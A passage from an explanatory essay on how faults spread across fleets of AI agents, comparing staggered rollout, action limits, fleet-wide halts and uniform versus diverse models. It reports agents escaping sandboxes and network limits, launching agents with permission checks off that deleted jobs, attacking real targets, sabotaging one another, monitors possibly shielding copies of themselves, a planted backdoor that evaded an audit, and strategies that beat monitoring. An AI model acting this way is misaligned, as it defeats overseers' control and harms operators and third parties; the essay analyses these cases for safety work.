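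Giving agents different tools can contain faults that they would share even if they ran different models. If half the agents use one database connector and half use another, a bad update to either reaches only half the fleet. As with two models, the average number of failures does not fall, and two connectors take more work to maintain than one. A weakness in the agents' shared weights can still affect both halves.

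Checks that do not use a language model offer a more fundamental kind of variety. According to Ghanem, fixed-rule software and formal proofs, for the faults they cover, do not share a language model's blind spots. For example, a simple program could block every deletion until it confirmed that the new copy of a database matched the original. It would work whichever model ran the agent and however the agent justified the deletion. But someone has to think of the rule first, and an error in the rule affects every agent at once.

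Ghanem also proposes measuring whether a checker is independent of the agent it checks by dividing its miss rate on the agent's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted independently. The ratio is 1 if the two are independent. If a checker misses 2 percent of planted mistakes and 10 percent of the agent's own, the ratio is 5, and multiplying the agent's failure rate by 2 percent would understate the risk by a factor of five. The planted mistakes have to be realistic and about as hard to spot as the agent's own, since otherwise the ratio partly measures how obvious they were.

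### Staggered rollout

In a staggered rollout, the operator gives a new version to a small share of the fleet, watches for trouble, and widens its use in steps. If a flaw makes 1 percent of instances fail per hour, a first stage of 1,000 instances has about ten failures in the first hour, compared with about 1,000 in a full release to 100,000 instances. The smaller stage therefore avoids 99 percent of that hour's failures. In the fleet from the earlier examples, 1,000 instances normally have one failure every ten days, so ten in an hour would be hard to miss, and the operator could withdraw the new version before it spread further.

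Rarer failures take longer to appear. If the flaw makes one in 10,000 instances fail each hour, a stage of 1,000 instances must run for 30 hours to have a 95 percent chance of showing at least one failure. After one hour, there is a 90 percent chance that none has failed. The same flaw would cause ten failures an hour across the full fleet, compared with its usual ten a day.

The first users also need to resemble the rest. If one customer in 10,000 has a file that triggers the flaw, a random group of 1,000 customers has only about a 10 percent chance of including such a customer. Volunteers who like trying new software may be even less representative.

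A staged rollout loses this benefit if the trigger comes after the rollout is complete. In the earlier example of the accounting program, a model could pass every stage in January and still fail throughout the fleet when the new date format arrived in March. The operator would be back to 1,000 failures an hour. The maker of the accounting program could have prevented this by staggering its own update, but some triggers, such as a leap day or an election result, can't be staggered.

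Staggering can also do harm when the new version is a fix. If the current version has the flaw that makes 1 percent of instances fail per hour, about 990 of the other 99,000 instances will fail while the operator tests the fix on 1,000 for an hour. An operator may reasonably accept the risk of sending an urgent fix to everyone, as OpenAI did when it changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce flattery.

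OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's progress into research, internal deployment and external deployment. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. The model has no internet access during training. Employees then use it for real work, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a further checkpoint where developers would need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning.

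These stages expand the range of users, the model's access and the number of instances. OpenAI's staff give the model long and difficult programming jobs, so they may find a tendency to take reckless shortcuts, but they are less likely to discover that it mishandles a hospital's billing software. To make its tests more realistic, the company also replays records of employees' work with its coding agent Codex, but those records would also include little work on hospital billing.

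### Staggered timing

Operators often schedule routine jobs for the same time, such as midnight or the end of the month. Suppose each of 100,000 agents does one short job a day, and a tool they all need breaks for one hour at a random time. If every job runs at midnight, there is a 1 in 24 chance that the fault hits all of them. If the operator spreads the jobs evenly over the day, the fault always hits about 4,200. The average number of jobs hit is the same under both schedules, but spreading them reduces the worst case from 100,000 to about 4,200.

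Spreading the work can also reduce the average number of failures when a fault lasts. In the earlier story about moving customers' data to a new server, every agent met the same blocked safety check on the same night. If the operator had spread the move over ten nights, about a tenth of the agents would have met it on the first, and she could have checked the results the next morning and stopped the rest. If nobody had checked the results, all the agents would still have met it by the tenth night.

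Staggering when agents start is one of the easiest measures to adopt, since it needs no second model or new software. Its main drawback is delay, which is unacceptable for some jobs. An agent that pays salaries has to finish by payday, and one that responds to a cyberattack has to act at once. Staggering can even make contagion worse, because agents that start later may read files that earlier ones have corrupted.

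### Limits on what one agent can touch

An operator can also make each failure less harmful by restricting what agents can do. If an agent can edit drafts but not send them, or read a database but not delete it, a shock does less damage even if every instance fails. Unlike testing for particular triggers, these restrictions work against causes that nobody has foreseen. However, the agents can do less useful work, or people have to approve more of it.

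A limit on each agent may still allow a huge total. If 100,000 agents can each spend up to $10,000 without approval, a common shock could cost $1 billion. The operator also needs a limit on the fleet as a whole. Suppose customers of the sudden fleet normally request 200 deletions an hour, and the operator's software allows at most 300. If the bad afternoon lasts five hours, the agents delete at most 1,500 databases instead of 36,500. On an unusually busy day, some legitimate deletions would have to wait. A fleet-wide limit is also hard to apply when the agents belong to hundreds of unconnected firms, because each firm sees only its own deletions.

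Delaying an action can work better than prohibiting it. For example, if deleted data stay recoverable for a week, a customer can use her agent normally and the operator has a week to notice a disaster. The operator pays for the extra storage, and the agents must not have permission to erase the recoverable data.

Limits on agents can share a weak point. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents could all write to an internal service that supplied software packages. According to 日本時事新聞, they used it as a message board and a route to the internet. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI has since changed its network so that one compromised job alone cannot open access to the internet or to internal networks. The company also puts each research job behind three successive barriers and has groups of its strongest models try to break through them.

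Such testing needs to continue as models become more persistent. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox so that it could upload its work to a public code repository. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. If one copy can find such a weakness, other copies with the same weights and task in identical sandboxes probably can too.

### Halting the whole fleet

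If agents are still causing damage, an operator can stop them all. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that does this for the company's research jobs, including training and evaluation. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. Because it acts on the servers that run the model, it works even if the researcher who wrote the job's program included no way to stop the job.

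Noticing the problem and deciding to act can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. In a fleet of 100,000 instances where 1 percent fail per hour, similar delays would allow about 250 failures before the alert, about 2,500 more before the decision to stop, and about ten in the last 35 seconds.

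The most useful improvement would therefore be a faster decision to stop. OpenAI's system now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet. This rule suits research, where few jobs are urgent and a model in training should never be online. In a fleet that serves customers, a false alarm could trigger an automatic halt and cause an outage for everyone. An operator can limit the disruption by first stopping only the agents that share the suspected model version or tool, but this requires knowing what the failing agents have in common.

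A fleet-wide halt can come too late even if the operator orders it immediately. If the deletions are spread evenly over one minute and the operator orders a halt at the first one, more than half the databases are gone 35 seconds later. A halt protects customers much better when combined with measures that slow the damage, such as limiting deletions per hour or spreading the work over several nights.

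Every agent also shares the halting system. OpenAI built Control Room to stop model output if Control Room itself goes down, so that agents cannot run without it. In a fleet that serves customers, a fault in a halting system designed this way would stop every agent at once and interrupt service. That is usually better than letting them run unsupervised, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave neither copy usable. Before relying on a halt, an operator should test whether her agents can stop in the middle of a task without causing the damage the halt is meant to prevent.

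## Is one uniform model easier to make safe than many different ones?

An operator who splits her fleet between five models limits how many agents one flaw can affect, but she has five models to test. On the same budget, each model gets a fifth of the testing and is more likely to be deployed with a serious flaw. With a single model, she is less likely to have a flaw anywhere in the fleet, but any flaw she misses is in every agent.

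### The case for one model

Suppose the operator can do 30,000 test runs, each in a different context, and sees no failures. If she has one model, the rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at 1 in 10,000. If she has five models and gives each 6,000 runs, the limit is 1 in 2,000 for each. She can write the tests once, but she still has to run them on all five models and investigate five sets of odd results.

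In a uniform fleet, one copy's failure is also evidence about all the others. When Anthropic replayed recorded runs from its security incidents, the results applied to any instance of the same model in the same situation. Anthropic also published the transcript of a Mythos 5 incident so that others could build on its analysis. The transcript helps operators of Mythos 5 much more than operators of another company's model. Retraining a shared model also fixes every copy. If a fleet uses five models, the operator has to find out which of the others have the same flaw and may then have to wait for several developers to fix it.

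Uniformity helps most with flaws that cause a steady trickle of failures. Suppose people notice one failure in ten and can repair the model at once. Each flaw then causes ten failures on average before anyone finds it, whether the model runs the whole fleet or a fifth of it. If a well-tested model has a 5 percent chance of such a flaw, the uniform fleet can expect 0.5 failures. If five less-tested models each have a 15 percent chance, they average 0.75 flaws in total and can expect 7.5 failures. People also find a flaw sooner in the uniform fleet, because the ten failures arrive five times as fast. A slow repair shrinks the ratio between the two totals, since a flaw in the uniform fleet causes failures at five times the rate until it is fixed, but with these numbers the uniform fleet still has fewer failures on average.

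### Catching a model that tries repeatedly

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report also relies on repetition, in its argument that a model misbehaving inside the company would probably try many times and be caught at least once. The mathematics behind the first part of that argument is in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which the company published in April about an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. If a model has n good opportunities to attack and takes each one independently with probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is

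np(1 − p)^(n − 1).

This is highest when p is 1/n, and it then approaches 1/e, or 37 percent, as n grows. Even a model that had tuned its attack rate to produce a single attack would therefore have about a 63 percent chance of attacking either never or at least twice. (The formula printed in the document leaves out a "1 −", but the 63 percent is correct.)

The calculation is weaker evidence than it seems for Anthropic's claim that the model "would likely attack multiple times if it tried it at least once". At that rate, the 63 percent combines a 37 percent chance of no attack with a 26 percent chance of two or more. If the model attacks at all, the chance that it does so only once is 58 percent. The claim is right for a model that attacks more often. With five attacks expected, the chance of exactly one is about 3 percent.

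Repeated attacks are more likely when all the agents in a fleet run the same model, because every copy shares its flaws. If a flawed model would attack five times on average when running the whole fleet, it would attack only once on average when running a fifth of it. The chance of exactly one attack, which monitors have only one opportunity to catch, would then rise from 3 to 37 percent.

The number of attempts made before one is caught depends on how much traffic the monitors review. In April, the more thorough of Anthropic's two main monitors reviewed a quarter of the exchanges in which the most common kinds of agent took an action, and 0.2 percent of other traffic that showed signs of tool use. If a monitor recognises every attempt it reviews, reviewing a quarter of attempts gives it a 95 percent chance of having caught at least one after 11 attempts. If it reviews 0.2 percent, reaching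 the same chance takes about 1,500 attempts. Anthropic's other main monitor covered more of the traffic but received only the model's output, not the prompt.

More attempts don't make detection more likely if the monitor misses all of them for the same reason. A researcher from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found that about 7.5 of ten human-designed strategies largely failed to get past the current monitor. The best strategy succeeded nearly every time. If all copies of a model used the same strategy, chosen at random from the ten, there might be about a one-in-four chance that the monitor would miss every attempt, however many there were. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview was unlikely to find the best strategies without being told about them. That is plausible, but if one copy found such a strategy, others with the same weights might well find it too.

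Zvi also doubts the argument because staff already see and tolerate some misbehaviour, so dangerous misbehaviour might not stand out. He points out that Anthropic overlooked three of its security incidents until events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Those incidents involved six runs, so repetition had not been enough to get them noticed.

In another case, the agents' actions were discovered because of the damage they caused. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a review on the security blog ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an open-ended task to an agent that the company's automated monitoring did not cover. Old instructions led it to launch other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but there is no monitoring record to confirm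 this.

### The case for several models

Testers always miss some flaws. If a fleet is split evenly among five models with different flaws, each flaw affects at most a fifth of the agents. When a flaw is found, the operator can withdraw the model that has it and give its work to the other four while the developer repairs it. In a uniform fleet, the operator has to choose between leaving flawed agents running and stopping all the work, and a hospital or a bank may feel it has to leave them running.

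Different models can also check one another. When models split the work, each can do damage by itself, so every added model is another possible source of failure. But if one model has to approve what another does, both must fail before damage occurs. Safety engineers call layering protections in this way "defence in depth".

Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, show how much the benefit of combining safety techniques depends on whether they fail independently. If a developer uses ten techniques, each with a 10 percent chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the chance is 10 percent, the same as with one technique.

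Dung and Mai examined whether seven techniques for making AI systems safe would fail under the same conditions. The techniques include training a model on people's ratings, having two models debate in front of a human judge, and adjusting a model's internal activity. Dung and Mai considered seven conditions that might defeat them, including a sudden jump in capability, models that learn early in training to feign good behaviour, and developers who won't accept the loss of performance that safety may require. They tentatively conclude that many of these conditions would defeat more than one technique, although the techniques differ noticeably. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't measure how correlated the failures would be.

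They also argue that a developer should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails in different conditions from the others. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 10 percent of difficult cases. One monitor misses only 5 percent of harmful actions in general, but it misses 40 percent of this agent's because it shares the agent's blind spots. It therefore lets harm through in 4 percent of difficult cases. A cruder monitor that misses 20 percent of harmful actions of every kind lets harm through in only 2 percent of them.

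Anderson thinks a monitor should always be a different model from the agents it watches, ideally from a different family, because a trigger that makes many agents misbehave at once might do the same to a monitor that has the same weights and reads the same text. Developers usually use a different model already, but it is less common for the monitor to come from a different family. For example, Anthropic monitored Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6, a different model from the same family.

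A monitor might also recognise bad behaviour by another copy of itself and choose not to report it. Anthropic tested for this in several small investigations and saw nothing concerning, but says the scenarios were probably not very realistic. A monitor from another family seems less likely to fail in either way, though models from different companies still share many errors.

Changing the model does not fix a weakness in the surrounding software. According to ai.rud.is, about 50,000 people working for Anthropic's outside data suppliers used its models from May 2025 to April 2026 without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. The blocking and the log of flagged requests looked like separate safeguards, but one setting had turned off both, so nobody could review what the classifiers would have flagged. Anthropic later examined the stored transcripts and found no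 evidence of concerning misuse.

Variety can also cause failures that a uniform fleet wouldn't have. Anderson describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude agents shared a codebase but had slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents often tried to stop one another, and some used self-replicating malware for sabotage. These agents differed in their instructions, not their weights, but two models that interpreted the same instruction differently could conflict in a similar way.

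### One model against five

A simple calculation shows when each side is right. A single model runs the whole fleet and has a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw. The alternative is five models that each run a fifth of the fleet. If each has a 5 percent chance of a flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that at least one model is flawed is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23 percent.

The chance that three or more are flawed, and so that most of the fleet is, comes from the binomial formula:

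10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12 percent.

Splitting the fleet therefore makes it more than four times as likely that at least part of the fleet is flawed, but about 40 times less likely that most of it is.

This comparison assumes that each of the five models is tested as well as the single one. If the five split one testing budget instead, each is more likely to be flawed, and how much more depends on how effective the testing is. Suppose an untested model has a 20 percent chance of a serious flaw, and the full budget finds and repairs three flaws in four, which leaves 5 percent. If each fifth of the budget removes the same share of the remaining risk, a model tested with one fifth has a 15 percent chance of a flaw. The chance of at least one flawed model among five is then 56 percent, and the chance of three or more is 2.7 percent. That is still lower than the single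 model's 5 percent, but the advantage has shrunk from a factor of about 40 to a factor of about two.

If the flaw rate rises to about 19 percent, the chance that most of the fleet is flawed is again 5 percent, and splitting no longer has an advantage. The rate could easily be higher if new models are very unreliable. Suppose an untested model has a 50 percent chance of a serious flaw, and spending the full budget on it cuts that chance by nine-tenths. The single model again has a 5 percent chance of being flawed. But five models that split the budget equally each have a 32 percent chance, and the chance that three or more are flawed is 18 percent. Splitting the budget therefore does more harm when an operator relies more on testing to make a model safe.

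The models may also have flaws in common. Let c be the chance of a flaw that affects all five, and q each model's chance of a separate flaw. Each model's total chance of a flaw is c + (1 − c)q, and the chance that most of the fleet is flawed is

c + (1 − c) × P(three or more separate flaws).

The table keeps each model's total chance of a flaw at the figure shown while the shared part varies.

| Arrangement | At least one model flawed | Most of the fleet flawed |
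|---|---|---|
| One model, 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Five models, 5% each, no shared flaw | 23% | 0.12% |
| Five models, 5% each, including 1% shared | 19% | 1.1% |
| Five models, 15% each, no shared flaw | 56% | 2.7% |
| Five models, 15% each, including 1% shared | 54% | 3.2% |
| Five models, 15% each, including 3.7% shared | 48% | 5% |
| Five models, 19% each, no shared flaw | 65% | 5% |

For the well-tested models, a 1 percent chance of a shared flaw makes it about nine times as likely that most of the fleet has a flaw. The same chance matters less for the poorly tested models, which already had a fair chance of three separate flaws. If a quarter of their 15 percent risk is shared, they lose their advantage over the single model.

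Some sharing of this kind is likely. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran one security exercise 122 times on several models with internet access. According to ai.rud.is, ten runs took unsanctioned action against real targets. Of the 19 actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Without the number of runs for each model, we can't tell from these figures how much more prone Mythos 5 was to such actions. But models from two companies took them in the same exercise, though with some of their usual safeguards removed.

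### Which failure is intolerable?

A uniform fleet is the better choice where any single failure would be intolerable. One danger on Anthropic's list is a model that copies its own weights out of the company and keeps operating on its own. If one escape would be a disaster, it would hardly help that the other four models had not escaped. The relevant figures are in the middle column of the table, where one well-tested model has a 5 percent chance of a flaw and every set of five has at least a 19 percent chance.

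Several models are better than one where people can cope with scattered failures but not with a widespread one. In the database fleets, for example, a company can restore a few customers' records each day but not 36,500 at once. The right-hand column is the relevant one for such a fleet, and it favors five models over one unless too little testing or shared flaws have removed the advantage.

Many fleets fall between these cases. If harm grows with the square of the number of failures, as in the repair queue, and all the flawed models fail at the same time, the expected harm from five independent models is

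p(1 − p)/5 + p²,

where p is each model's chance of a flaw and the failure of the whole fleet counts as 1. The single model's expected harm is 0.05. Five models have an expected harm of 0.012 if p is 5 percent and 0.048 if p is 15 percent, so thinner testing uses up nearly all the benefit. If 1 percentage point of that 15 percent is shared, the figure is 0.054 and the single model is slightly better.

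An operator can run all her agents on one thoroughly tested model and have a model from another family approve their riskiest actions. The second model takes some of the testing budget, but if it can only block actions, its mistakes will delay work rather than delete data. The operator then keeps most of the benefits of uniformity and gains a check that is less likely to share the agents' errors.

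### Flaws that stay dormant

Much of the case for uniformity depends on finding a flaw before it does great damage. But a dormant flaw causes no failures until its trigger arrives, so there are no early failures to learn from. When the trigger reaches a uniform fleet, ten thousand agents may fail within the same minute.

Anthropic has shown that such a flaw can survive an audit. To test its methods, the company trained a model to put bugs into code only once it had worked in several separate contexts with the same memory file. The alignment audit missed the flaw, although audits had succeeded in all the earlier exercises. Monitoring did detect the harmful behaviour when it occurred. Anthropic points out that a real model with this flaw would do no harm under its staff's current use of agents unless something changed, such as the introduction of a new tool. A tool that gave every agent a lasting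 memory file, for example, might activate the flaw throughout a fleet within days.

Anthropic acknowledges that a model with harmful goals might also do nothing noticeable for many months to avoid being caught. A clean record would then be no evidence that it was safe. The company considers such waiting very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, partly because it would expect less careful models to have revealed such goals first.

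Dormant flaws also remove the main disadvantage of diversity. If testing can't find a flaw, the flaw is equally likely whether the tests are concentrated on one model or divided among five. Suppose each model has a 5 percent chance of a dormant flaw. The chance that most of the fleet is flawed is then 5 percent with one model and 0.12 percent with five, if the flaws are independent. Separate flaws will probably have different triggers too, so even three flawed models may fail years apart. After the first failure, the operator can search the other four models for similar weaknesses, while the operator of a uniform fleet gets no such warning.

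The uniform fleet is still less likely to contain a dormant flaw, with a 5 percent chance compared with 23 percent for the mixed fleet. So someone who can't tolerate even one failure should prefer it, but only because it has fewer models that could be flawed. She can no longer count on better testing or earlier detection.

Anthropic argues that even a sudden turn might be detected in time. If harmful instructions had to spread to hundreds of instances over a few days, an employee or monitor would probably come across them. This argument applies to contagion, but not to a common cause such as an overnight software update. Anthropic also says that monitoring after the fact is unsuitable for actions that can't be undone.

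Irreversible actions therefore need to be checked before they happen. A model from another family can check them, unless the same trigger misleads it too, as the mislabelled databases in the earlier example might. In that case, the checker would have to confirm each database's status from a separate record.
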